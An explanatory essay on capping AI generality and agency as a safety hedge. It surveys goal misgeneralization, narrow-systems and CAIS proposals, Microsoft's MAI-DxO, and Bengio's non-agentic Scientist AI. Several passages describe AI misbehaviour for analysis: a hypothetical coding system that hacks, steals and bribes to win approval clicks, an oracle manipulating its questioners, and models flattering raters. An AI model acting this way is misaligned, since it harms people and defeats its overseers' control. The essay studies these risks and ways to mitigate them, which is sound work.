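# Limiting the generality and agency of AI as a hedge against capabilities outrunning alignment

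## What generality and agency are, and why some propose to limit them

Some people propose limiting the generality and agency of artificial intelligence as a safety measure. They want developers to build systems that excel at one kind of work, or that predict and answer without acting, instead of the general-purpose agents that leading AI companies now sell. Here, a "cap" means any deliberate limit of this kind, whether it comes from a design choice, a company policy or a law.

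The case for limiting generality and agency starts from a gap in what researchers know about alignment. An AI system is aligned if its goals and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. A system can be aligned in the situations it encountered during training but become misaligned in new ones while keeping its skills. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, describes alignment as an open scientific problem.

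Generality and agency are separate properties, and either can be limited without limiting the other. They are easy to confuse because the most familiar AI products now have a good deal of both.

### Generality

Generality is the breadth of tasks and situations in which a system performs well, including ones its developers did not train it for. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, sets out an influential scale of stages on the way to artificial general intelligence. Its two main axes are performance (depth), which is how a system compares with people at a given task, and generality (breadth), which is "the range of tasks for which an AI system reaches a target performance threshold" (quoted in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, 2025). Generality in this sense depends on the threshold chosen, so a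 chatbot that writes passable verse, code and legal letters is general if the threshold is low but may not be if it is raised.

Performance runs from level 0 (no AI) through "emerging" (equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better), "competent" (at least the median skilled adult), "expert" (at least the 90th percentile) and "virtuoso" (at least the 99th) to "superhuman" (better than everybody). Each level has a narrow and a general version. As *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the scale, narrow systems handle a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while general systems handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. At level 0, a calculator is narrow and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small jobs online, is general.

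Morris and colleagues put AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, at the virtuoso level of narrow AI and the chatbots of the time at the lowest level of general AI. Chatbots have since improved considerably. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that leading systems matched or beat experts on standardised tests across a range of professional and scientific subjects.

Two columns may be too few, since Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that generality comes in degrees. They propose five levels above zero, from mastery of a single game to the full range of human cognitive work. Researchers also disagree about how to label systems that predict protein structures. According to *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate agents, Morris and colleagues give protein-structure prediction as an example of narrow capability. Bengio and colleagues, however,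 classify AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, as general-purpose AI because scientists can adapt such models to related tasks, such as finding where small molecules bind. Whether anyone can measure generality formally is a separate problem.

### Agency and autonomy

Agency is the degree to which a system chooses actions over time to bring about outcomes. Usage of the term varies even more than usage of "generality". Lassiter and Bent found no standard definition of "agent", and note that OpenAI emphasizes the independent completion of tasks in its definition, while Anthropic emphasizes a model's control over its own process and its use of tools.

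Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, declined to draw a line between agents and everything else. They listed four features that tend to raise a system's agency, particularly in combination:

- underspecification: how far the system can reach a goal without concrete instructions on how to reach it;
- directness of impact: how far its actions affect the world with no person in between;
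- goal-directedness: how far it acts as if its designers had built it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective;
- long-term planning: how far its decisions depend on one another over time in the service of a goal, or its predictions cover a long horizon.

A literature review illustrates how systems differ in agency. A person using a search engine types the queries, picks the papers, reads them and writes the text. A more agentic system needs only the topic and does the rest. This saves the person work but also removes their chance to decide which papers matter.

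Autonomy is the degree to which a system acts without a person approving its steps. Chan and colleagues match it most closely to directness of impact. To show how autonomy differs from agency, they give the example of factory robots, which can run for a long time without an operator but only do a fixed job on the product in front of them. They call these robots autonomous but deny that they have agency. Conversely, a coding assistant that must ask permission before every command has little autonomy, though it may be choosing each command as a step in a long plan. If its user switches off the permission prompts, it becomes much more autonomous without any change in its planning. Morris and colleagues also grade autonomy separately from their other two axes, as a matter of how people and the system work together. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) singles out this point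 for its clarity.

### Four systems, two properties

Four kinds of system fill the four combinations of breadth and agency.

| | Not an agent, or not clearly one | An agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | A protein-structure predictor, which takes a sequence of amino acids and returns a likely shape | A chess program, which picks moves in order to win and has no moves outside the game |
| **General** | A language model before assistant training, which continues any text it receives | A coding agent, which takes a request, then plans, edits files, runs tests and tries again |

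The protein predictor may be far better than any person at its task, but it doesn't make a sequence of choices or steer toward an outcome. A chess program does both and scores high on goal-directedness and long-term planning, but it has almost no direct impact outside the game.

The bottom row needs more explanation. Developers first train a language model to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, then train it to behave as a helpful assistant. After the first stage, the model can continue a sonnet, a proof or a computer program, so it is general. It is described only as "not clearly an agent" because *From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues that a language model answering questions in a persistent world is already an agent whose actions are text. A coding agent is such a model after further training, placed inside a scaffold, which is software that calls the model repeatedly and gives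 it memory and tools.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scores for real systems show the same separation. On their scales, which run from 0 to 5, a Waymo self-driving car gets 4 for autonomy and 2 for generality. ChatGPT-3.5, the 2022 chatbot, gets 2 for autonomy and 3 for generality. AlphaGo gets 3 and 1. So the car acts with much less supervision than the chatbot and can do far fewer kinds of thing. (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel themselves count generality as one component of agency. Chan and colleagues' list has no entry for breadth, and theirs is the more useful convention when the question is which of the two to cap.)

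Generality and agency can vary separately, but developers may not be able to keep increasing one without raising the other. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who wants to keep AI below a certain combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence, concedes in *Keep the Future Human* (2023) that pushing very hard on any one of these tends to raise the others.

### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

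An older vocabulary, still common in this debate, classifies hypothetical AI systems by their agency without specifying their breadth. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced it in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI much more capable than people. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, defines four types. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another. A sovereign acts autonomously in the world to pursue objectives that may be very long-range. A tool is software not designed to pursue goals, like ordinary programs such as a spreadsheet.

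Building an oracle limits an AI's agency without limiting its generality, because an oracle can have any amount of knowledge. Designers can also limit generality instead of agency. *From Superintelligence*, a set of study notes on the book *Superintelligence*, lists genies confined to a single domain among the variants.

Bostrom saw little difference between genies and sovereigns, and thought each type of system could more or less emulate the others, so they do not differ in what they could ultimately do. But he did see a practical difference between oracles and genies. A genie needs access to the world to carry out its commands, so an operator who plans to contain a system tightly might do better to deny it that access and ask it for blueprints instead. He was more sceptical about tools. As *Superintelligence 16: Tool AIs* reconstructs his argument, a strong enough search for solutions more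 or less amounts to having a goal, so a powerful tool would share the troublesome features of an agent.

### How skills can carry over when the goal does not

Training feedback depends only on what a system does in the training situations. If the developers intend a goal *U*, but another goal *Ũ* requires the same behaviour in every one of those situations, no amount of correct feedback can distinguish the two, and training may produce a system that pursues either. In new situations, *U* and *Ũ* can require different behaviour. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this condition goal-environment ambiguity. It makes goal misgeneralization possible, in which the system is robustly capable in the new situations by the standard of *Ũ* but does very badly by the standard of *U*.

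*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds to the definition that the system must still have the skills to achieve the intended goal in the new setting, since otherwise it has simply broken. One agent in the paper failed in both ways. In a simulated three-dimensional world, it earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, and it learned to do so by following an expert bot. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. When they swapped the expert for a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent steered around every obstacle, followed the bot, and kept incurring penalties that it could observe. It did much worse than an agent moving at random. The reward was correct throughout, so this differs from the better-known problem of developers rewarding the wrong thing.

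The classic demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles, some of them moving, to reach a coin at the far right. Hitting an obstacle kills the character, and only the coin earns reward. Software generates as many levels as a researcher wants, so an agent can practise on a huge variety of them.

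In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Lauro Langosco and colleagues used the game to test which goals agents learn. They trained agents by reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. During training, the coin was worth 10 points and always sat next to a wall at the right-hand end of the level. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. An agent could still reach the end competently, but would miss the coin on the way. Getting the coin and going to the right-hand end had earned identical reward in training, and in the new levels the agent's behaviour fitted the unintended goal of going to the end.

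To see how consistent the failure was, Langosco and colleagues trained several agents, varying the share of levels in which the coin was placed at random. Agents failed less often as that share increased. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and also tested the original agent with the coin made invisible. Its score hardly changed, which suggests that it had been collecting coins by accident. They also found that a little variety in training helped a lot. Agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find it anywhere in the level.

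Later researchers found other remedies. *CoinRun* (2023) reports an agent that learned the intended goal by continuing to train in the altered levels without reward information from them, and *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) addresses the choice of training levels. The problem is therefore tractable in the coin game, but Langosco and colleagues knew which feature to vary because they had picked it. Shah and colleagues point out that a system in real use depends on countless features that stayed fixed during its training, such as the absence of a pandemic, and that the hard part is anticipating all the ones that matter. They also concede that they designed many of their examples to go wrong, so the examples are weak evidence of how often this happens in practice.

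The mechanism doesn't require an agent or a general system. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues about evaluating expressions with exactly two unknowns. In each dialogue, the model asks for the missing values and then answers. When given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, Gopher still asked "What's 6?" before answering. Shah and colleagues interpret some failures of image classifiers the same way, such as a skin-lesion classifier that was more likely to report cancer when the photograph contained a ruler. Any of the four systems in the table could fail like this.

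The lesion classifier can do no more than mislead a doctor. Alongside such cases, Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical coding system with internet access. Its developers wanted useful software changes, but it learned the goal of getting people to click the button that accepts its changes. For a long time, writing useful code is the best way to get clicks. Once the system is capable enough, it breaks into other computers, steals money and bribes people to click. Shah and colleagues call the story quite implausible as written, but say they know of no concrete technical reason that rules out a catastrophe of this kind.

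### The hedge

Advocates of these limits argue that if nobody knows how to make alignment generalize, developers should build systems whose failure would matter less. A cap on generality limits the competence that makes a wrong goal dangerous. Outside its domain, a narrow system should break down like the agent with the upside-down view, and have little skill for pursuing a mistaken aim. A cap on agency limits what a system can do without a person. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) observes that chatbots mostly do harm when people act on what they produce, whereas agents can do it directly. A system that only answers therefore leaves a person with the chance to refuse. Neither cap makes a system aligned, and Aguirre claims only that AI of this kind is not inherently unsafe, much as a chainsaw is not inherently unsafe but a pet tiger is. Some advocates would cap breadth; others, including Yoshua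 Bengio with his design for a non-agentic "Scientist AI", would keep breadth and remove the agency. Either cap is a hedge that gives up some usefulness for certain in exchange for protection if capabilities do spread to new situations faster than alignment, which the researcher Nate Soares calls the sharp left turn.

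## The case for narrow superhuman systems

In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre argues that the most acute risks come from systems that combine high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks), rather than from generality alone. He defines full artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system with all three at or above the level of top human experts, and he wants nobody to build one until people know how to control it. The alternatives he supports include narrow superhuman systems, which developers could make as good as they like at a single job because these systems lack generality and often autonomy too.

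### Where three properties meet

Aguirre offers a rough test for each property, with systems that pass and fail it.

| Property | A system is strong in it if it | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | carries out many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without much human oversight, or would after an easy change | self-driving cars, financial trading bots | GPT-4, image classifiers |
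| Generality | has a wide scope, does tasks that nobody deliberately trained it for, and can learn new ones | GPT-4, MuZero | AlphaFold, self-driving cars |
| Intelligence | matches human experts at the tasks it does best | AlphaFold, MuZero, o3 | GPT-4, Siri |

GPT-4 and o3 are OpenAI language models, and MuZero is a DeepMind program that learned several games without being given the rules. AlphaFold is strong only in intelligence by these tests.

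People have all three properties, and Aguirre thinks the combination is what makes them so effective. Software with the same combination could replace them wholesale. He imagines a research hospital where one system reads all the patient data and every new medical paper, suggests diagnoses, designs treatments, manages the clinical trials and schedules the staff, matching or beating the top specialist in each area. He then imagines a crime syndicate using the same system to hack, impersonate and blackmail thousands of victims at once, whereas a program that only reads X-rays would be of little use to it.

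Why should removing one property be enough? Aguirre's answer depends on which one is missing.

People can predict what kind of thing a narrow system will do. No person could foresee all of a top chess program's moves, but it only plays chess. General models are harder to predict. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to generate text, and it developed many abilities that its trainers neither predicted nor intended. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, so its failures are driving failures, and governments already regulate driving. For systems that act by themselves, Aguirre also wants a guarantee that limits what they can do. He defines a guarantee as a numerical probability of failure and a reason to believe that number.

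If a system lacks autonomy, as an oracle does, its user makes the decisions and takes the actions. But Aguirre thinks it may be hard to build an extremely general and capable system that nobody can easily turn into an autonomous one. He suggests crippling its ability to plan, or training it to avoid questions about what to do.

A system that is general and autonomous but not very intelligent, such as a limited personal assistant, lacks the ability to do enormous damage. Aguirre thought the language models of March 2025, when he published the essay, were in "something of a sweet spot" because they understood people well enough to avoid foolish moral mistakes but weren't smart enough to plan elaborate deceptions. This protection is the shortest-lived of the three, since every improvement in the models weakens it.

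He still does not consider a system with two of the properties safe. He expects such systems to need major efforts to manage, and his plan of compute limits and stricter liability would put more requirements on them than on systems with one. He makes an exception for an expert virology AI, which he thinks should probably face extra scrutiny even if it is narrow and passive. A cap on breadth protects against a system applying its skills in unexpected areas, but it does almost nothing to stop a person from misusing the one skill the system has.

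### What the world would give up

Aguirre also thinks people could get almost everything they want from AI without building AGI. His best evidence is that some of the most capable systems are already narrow. AlphaFold is one of them, and it took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that GPT-4 did. He argues that developers can probably devise a way to score performance on nearly any discrete, well-defined task and train a narrow system to beat people at it.

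People would supply the breadth that narrow systems lack. Nuclear physics already has physicists, and medicine has biologists and chemists who would make enormous use of better tools. Aguirre also cites modelling by the economist Anton Korinek and collaborators, in which productivity and wages both rise, up to a point, as software takes over more pieces of a job. Beyond that point, productivity keeps rising but wages collapse, because the software replaces the worker altogether. Tools that do only pieces of jobs would keep the economy below that point for longer, although Aguirre still expects heavy job losses over a period of years.

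He admits that cures for diseases would come later than they might with AGI, and calls this a real drawback. But he replies that if AGI has some huge benefit that tools cannot provide, humanity can still get it later, once somebody can build AGI safely, whereas a catastrophe would not allow a second attempt. That argument is strong for a civilization but much weaker for a person who is ill now, and the essay doesn't really settle how to weigh their interests against each other.

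There is also a technical difficulty, which is that some tasks that look narrow require broad knowledge. Fairly small systems can drive fairly reliably, but a system needs extensive knowledge of the world to reach the reliability that a safety-critical task demands. If many other valuable tasks are like driving, a strictly narrow system will often be mediocre. Aguirre proposes a middle course, in which a developer with a fixed computing budget could spend half of it on training a general model and the other half on making that model extremely good at a few things. The result would have superhuman skill in a narrow range, backed by "near-human general intelligence". This is a sensible engineering compromise, but it gives up the narrowness that made the chess program predictable.

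Aguirre's answer to whether people could manage a world full of such tools is "a clear...maybe". He thinks they probably could if they had the will and coordination, at least while the tools stay about as powerful as the most advanced systems of early 2025.

### Many services and no single agent

A hospital needs more than a protein predictor, so advocates of narrow systems have to explain how such systems can be broadly useful together. Aguirre proposes composite systems, in which AI components and ordinary software work together in ways people can follow. Only the whole system would be both highly general and highly capable. For details, he refers readers to others, including K. Eric Drexler, who had worked out a version of the idea at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

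In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objected to the way researchers typically pictured very advanced AI, as the mind of a rational agent that pursues its own utility. They had borrowed this picture from idealized models of human decision makers. Drexler proposed looking instead at how people produce AI systems, what the systems do, and what they make possible. People produce them through research and development, and the systems provide services by performing tasks. He called the resulting model Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS).

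Research and development consists of tasks, so services can perform it too. Suppose a clinic wants software that transcribes consultations in Welsh. One service gathers recordings, another trains a speech model on them, another tests the result, and the clinic receives a system that can only transcribe. Other services can improve the service that trains speech models in the same way. AI could therefore speed up the development of AI, perhaps enormously, without any one system rewriting itself in pursuit of a goal. The collection as a whole would be generally intelligent, because it could produce a service for almost any task, but each service would perform only its own task.

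Drexler argued that rapid AI progress does not require a general agent that improves itself. The EA Forum's *Comprehensive AI Services* quotes him describing agents as "a class of service-providing products" rather than a "natural or necessary engine of progress". People often assume that progress does depend on such an agent, in which case a cap on agents would also cap progress. If Drexler is right, developers could leave general agents out and give up much less progress than they expect.

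The main objection to relying on narrow systems is that somebody will build a general agent anyway. The blogger Scott Alexander raised a version of it in *Review of Eric Drexler, Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He allowed that task-oriented services could be safer and easier to control, but malicious people could still misuse them, and some researchers still worried about an agentic superintelligence. Drexler's own scheme supports that worry because it treats agency as an optional capability. A collection of services good enough to build almost any product could presumably build a general agent if a customer ordered one.

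The reply is that the agent would arrive in a world that already had superhuman services for security, forecasting and research, which people could use against it. Alexander accepted that such services might reduce the danger from rogue AIs. This seems right, but it assumes that the services are ahead when the agent arrives, which is a claim about the order of inventions rather than about safety engineering.

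Drexler may have been too confident about the order of inventions. Tobias Baumann (2020), in *Summary of Eric Drexler’s work on reframing AI safety*, saw merit in the ideas but thought people should be much more uncertain about AI than Drexler's texts often suggested. Since then, the leading companies have put enormous amounts of computation into single general models that each provide many services. Aguirre concedes that modular systems may take more engineering effort than one giant network, but hopes that limits on computation would make them the practical choice. So CAIS looks weaker as a forecast of what developers will do when left alone than as a proposal for what they could do under different incentives.

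### Humanist superintelligence

Microsoft has adopted much of this language. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of its AI division, announced a team to build what he calls humanist superintelligence. He describes it in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025) as very advanced systems that "tend towards the domain specific" and have real restrictions on their autonomy.

Suleyman argues that people would have to keep containing and aligning a constantly improving superintelligence forever, and that every laboratory, start-up and government would have to take part. He says that nobody he has met, whether developer, safety researcher or policy expert, has a reassuring answer to how they would guarantee its safety. He argues that a series of more focused superintelligences would pose "less severe alignment or containment challenges". Microsoft would start with particular problems in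 society and build systems to address them.

The approach also requires a company to give up some capability. *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Microsoft would put human control ahead of maximum capability. Suleyman told the news site Semafor that accelerating at all costs would be a "crazy suicide mission". He also acknowledges a collective action problem, since less safe kinds of superintelligence may develop faster and operate more freely.

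It is unclear how narrow Suleyman's programme is in practice. Two of the three applications he names, medicine and clean energy, are specific domains, though large ones. The third is an AI companion for everyone that helps people learn, act, be productive and feel supported, and it is hard to see what falls outside that. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) described the new team as a sign that Microsoft meant to catch up in the race to build AGI, while Suleyman's essay rejects the idea of such a race.

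Microsoft's products since then include both narrow models and more general or agentic ones. The website that carries Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) lists five of the division's latest models. Three of them each do one kind of task, which is generating speech, transcribing it or making images. MAI-Thinking-1 is a reasoning model for complex problems, which Microsoft advertises partly on its results on a software engineering test. MAI-Code-1.1-Flash writes code, and Microsoft calls it an "agentic model". Microsoft AI's *Our values in operation* describes plans to create a frontier healthcare model with the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, and to use it in the company's Copilot Health service.

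### MAI-DxO and the model underneath

Suleyman's main example of a domain-specific superintelligence is a diagnostic system, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO). It is a useful test of the whole argument because its results are excellent and its design is public.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark built from 304 difficult cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A doctor or an AI system starts with two or three sentences about a patient. At each turn it can ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A separate language model holds the full case file and reveals a finding only in answer to a specific request. If the file has no result for a test, that model invents one that fits the case, so that a missing result doesn't reveal that the test was unhelpful. Another model grades the final diagnosis against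 a rubric that physicians wrote, and the software adds up the cost of the tests.

MAI-DxO is designed to play this game well by having one language model act as a panel of five doctors. One doctor keeps a ranked list of the most likely conditions, one picks tests to distinguish between them, one argues against the leading theory, one vetoes expensive tests of little value, and one checks the panel's work for errors. The panel then agrees on the next action.

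DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese account of the research, describes a patient with months of falls, weak legs, bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 without the panel ran a series of tests for nerve disorders and ended with a vague explanation that combined several causes. MAI-DxO linked the bleeding gums to an earlier gastric bypass and a diet with almost no fruit, identified scurvy as a possible cause, and confirmed it with a vitamin C test.

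Microsoft published the full study in *Science* in October 2026. *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), a Korean news report, states that MAI-DxO was right on 83% of the journal cases, against 36% for physicians who could use textbooks and search the internet and 22% for physicians who could not. On records from American emergency admissions, it scored 80%, against 47% for physicians. The physicians were generalists, whereas a hospital would give cases this hard to specialists or a team. The comparison is therefore better evidence of what the system could add to an ordinary clinic than of whether it beats the best human care. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

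These are the benefits that advocates of narrow systems promise, in a domain where people badly want them. But MAI-DxO is not a narrow model. It runs on general ones. Nori and colleagues tried it with language models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Meta, and it raised their accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points. Their 2025 results with o3 show how much the general model contributes by itself:

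| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 20% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO, at its most accurate setting | 85.5% | $7,184 |

With only a short prompt telling it to act as a diagnostic assistant, o3 got almost four times as many cases right as the physicians. Having it simulate a panel of five doctors, at the cheaper setting, added about one percentage point of accuracy and cut costs by more than two thirds. That is valuable, but the general model had most of the diagnostic skill before Microsoft added the panel.

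A narrow product built on a general model may not count as capped. MAI-DxO fails Aguirre's definition of "narrow", under which a system has a fixed and quite limited scope of tasks that developers specifically designed and trained it for. Microsoft designed the panel for diagnosis, but o3's training covered far more than medicine. MAI-DxO comes closer to Aguirre's compromise of a narrow specialist with a general model behind it, but he wanted the general part to stay near human level, and MAI-DxO has no such limit. On the benchmark's website, *SDBench* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues) treats the underlying model as a replaceable part. A hospital that swapped in a stronger model would have the same five simulated doctors and the same medical purpose, with much more general ability underneath.

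A defender of the humanist programme could answer that the product should be judged by what it can do in use. Inside the benchmark, MAI-DxO can only ask, order and diagnose. In a clinic, a doctor could stand between its orders and the patient. If the model had learned a wrong goal, it would have few ways to act on it. These limits on actions and access offer real protection, but the case for narrow systems relied on limits on competence. The chess program is harmless outside chess because it has no other skills. Without the panel's instructions, o3 can still write software, draft contracts and discuss virology. MAI-DxO also chooses a sequence of tests to reach a diagnosis within a budget, so it is more of an agent than AlphaFold is.

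## The case for general but non-agentic AI

MAI-DxO is a specialised product, but most of its skill comes from the general model underneath. Some researchers would therefore keep AI systems general but remove their agency. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an early version of this case in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), a critique of a group trying to work out how to give a superintelligent agent safe goals.

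Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which compares possible routes and displays the one that scores best on a measure such as travel time. It plans far better than a person could, but the driver can follow the route, ask for another or ignore it. Karnofsky called such software a tool and thought very advanced AI could work the same way. An agent calculates which action would maximise some quantity and then performs it. A tool makes the same calculation but then explains the result to a person, including what the action would probably lead to and which alternatives score well. Since the two differ only in the last step, a tool gives up little capability. But Bostrom worried that a strong search for solutions amounts to having a goal, and this worry applies to the calculation, which a tool still makes.

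An oracle, an AI that only answers questions, is similar to a tool. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom reviewed ways to control a superintelligent oracle, such as isolating it physically or shaping its motives. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. Answering is a kind of action, so an oracle with a goal could choose answers that lead its questioners to bring that goal about.

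Confining an AI system does not change its goals. Scientist AI is the most developed attempt to train a system that has no goals to advance through its answers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed it as an alternative to the general agents that leading companies are building. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning at the Université de Montréal, is now scientific director of LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that is developing the design.

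### Intelligence without goals

*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a non-technical account from LawZero, divides agency into three "pillars". Affordances are the actions open to a system. Goal-directedness is its tendency to favour some outcomes over others. Intelligence is its ability to learn, remember and reason. It argues that removing any one of them greatly reduces the risk, and proposes keeping the intelligence, restricting the affordances and bringing goal-directedness as close to zero as possible.

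By their test, a system has a goal if it prefers one outcome to another when all else is equal. A chess engine prefers winning to losing. An image classifier that simply fits its training examples has no such preference, but it gains one if its designers penalize mistakes on one class twice as heavily.

By this test, a language model that only predicts text has no goal of its own. Fornasiere and colleagues still think ordinary training data is a problem, because people write to persuade, entertain or coordinate, and a model that imitates their writing learns how they pursue those purposes. Assistant training adds a second problem, because developers commonly reward a model for answers that human raters like, which gives it an incentive to influence the raters, for instance by flattering them. Scientist AI has a separate remedy for each problem.

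### Facts, claims and theories

The remedy for imitation is to change the training data, a step LawZero calls contextualization. Before training, software would rewrite every document as a set of records, each either a fact or a report of what somebody said. Only direct measurements, the outputs of programs that somebody actually ran, and proven statements would count as facts. Everything else would be recorded as a claim made by a particular source at a particular time.

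If the internet filled up with pages asserting that the Earth is flat, an ordinary language model trained on them would become more likely to repeat the assertion. A system trained on contextualized data would instead learn more about the people who write such pages, and would have to infer the shape of the Earth from all the evidence.

It would do so by comparing theories. In the 2025 design, a world model proposes theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses them to answer questions. Each theory *T* starts with a prior weight, which is larger for simpler theories. Bayes' rule then raises the weights of theories that predicted the data *D* well and lowers the others. The resulting weights are called the posterior. The probability of a statement *y* is an average over all the theories, each counted according to its weight:

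P(*y* | *D*) = Σ P(*T* | *D*) × P(*y* | *T*, *D*)

If two theories fit the data equally well but disagree about *y*, the system doesn't have to choose between them. Its answer will reflect the disagreement.

No computer can list every theory, so the system has to approximate the average. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes two trained components for this. The Predictor takes a statement and a context and returns a probability. The Explainer suggests a few further statements that would help settle the question, and the Predictor estimates how likely each one is. For a mathematical conjecture, the Explainer might offer a proof sketch for the Predictor to check. The system repeats this with several sets of statements and averages the results.

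Whenever a record reports that somebody claimed *X*, the Explainer must include "*X* is true" among the possible explanations. This forces the Predictor to estimate how likely *X* is to be true, as well as who is likely to say it. Bengio and colleagues expect facts to work better as explanations than patterns of speech because facts are simpler. If a drug causes headaches, that one fact accounts for patients' complaints, doctors' notes and a regulator's warning, whereas a model of what each group tends to say would need a separate explanation for each. This is plausible for headaches but less obviously true for subjects in which nearly all the evidence is what people say, and the 2026 paper treats it as an assumption that experiments must check.

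### Training without a stake

The second remedy is a training objective that measures how far the Predictor's answers are from the posterior. This distance is zero only if the answers match the posterior on every question, so there is a single best solution, and more computing power should bring the system closer to it.

In Scientist AI, honesty means reporting the posterior and accuracy means approximating it, so a system that gets better at one should get better at the other. This property is attractive to anyone who worries that capabilities will generalize further than alignment. The reward in the coin game, by contrast, could not separate the intended goal from the unintended one. Proposals that only restrict a finished system have no comparable property. Even so, honesty and accuracy coincide exactly only at the best solution, which no real training run will reach.

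To keep goals from forming during training, Bengio and colleagues require it to be consequence-invariant, meaning that developers may never reward, penalise or select a Predictor for the effects its answers would have in the world. This excludes the usual kind of reinforcement learning. Developers may still train the Predictor to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. If a forecast later turns out well or badly, they can add that outcome to a future system's training data as an ordinary record, but they cannot use it to choose between saved versions of the current system.

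A toy case in the 2026 paper shows how the rule constrains a Predictor that satisfies it. A number moves up or down by one at each step, and publishing a forecast of the next move can shift the odds. Up and down are mirror images, so any push from the forecasts at +3 must be matched by an equal and opposite push at −3. The Predictor therefore can't steer the number to +5, which would mean pushing it upward from both places. It could still steer the number to zero, because zero is its own mirror image. The protection is partial, and it depends on the world having enough symmetries of this kind.

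Forecasts that affect their own subject are a further difficulty. If a trusted system announces that a bank will probably fail, depositors may withdraw their money and make it fail. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested asking for predictions about an imagined world in which the AI does not exist or has no influence. That removes the incentive to manipulate, but gives the wrong answer whenever the forecast would affect the outcome. The 2026 version estimates what would happen if the system announced each possible probability, then releases one that would still be correct once announced. If announcing a probability *q* made the chance of failure 0.1 + 0.8*q*, the only consistent forecast would be 0.5. Sometimes several forecasts are consistent, for example when a low probability would reassure depositors and a high one would cause a panic. The surrounding software then has to choose between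 them by explicit rules that people can audit, such as picking the safer number.

Fornasiere and colleagues admit that getting accurate answers to these "what if I announced *q*" questions is an open problem. It matters because the system can observe the result of only one announcement.

### The odds of a dangerous Predictor

Training starts from a random network, which is too incoherent to have goals, and moves towards a posterior that also has none. The danger lies between these two points, because a partly trained Predictor will make errors, and some patterns of error could help cause a disaster.

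Bengio and colleagues prove a bound on the chance of getting such a Predictor. They call a Predictor dangerous if deploying it, with safety checks in place, would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount compared with giving no answers at all. They sort all possible Predictors into bands according to how far they are from the posterior. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, and let *C* be the most that training can multiply the share within a band. Then, at every step of training:

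probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

If one Predictor in a billion were dangerous and training could make dangerous ones a thousand times more common, the chance of getting one would be at most one in a million. The proof takes a few lines. The hard part is showing that *C* and *R* are small, and Bengio and colleagues concede that nobody can compute either directly in practice.

They argue that *R* is small because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In their example, a Predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies, and the chatbot gradually harms 100 healthy users, with 100 critical replies to each. The Predictor would have to misjudge all 10,000 replies as safe. If one Predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be 10 to the power of −20,000.

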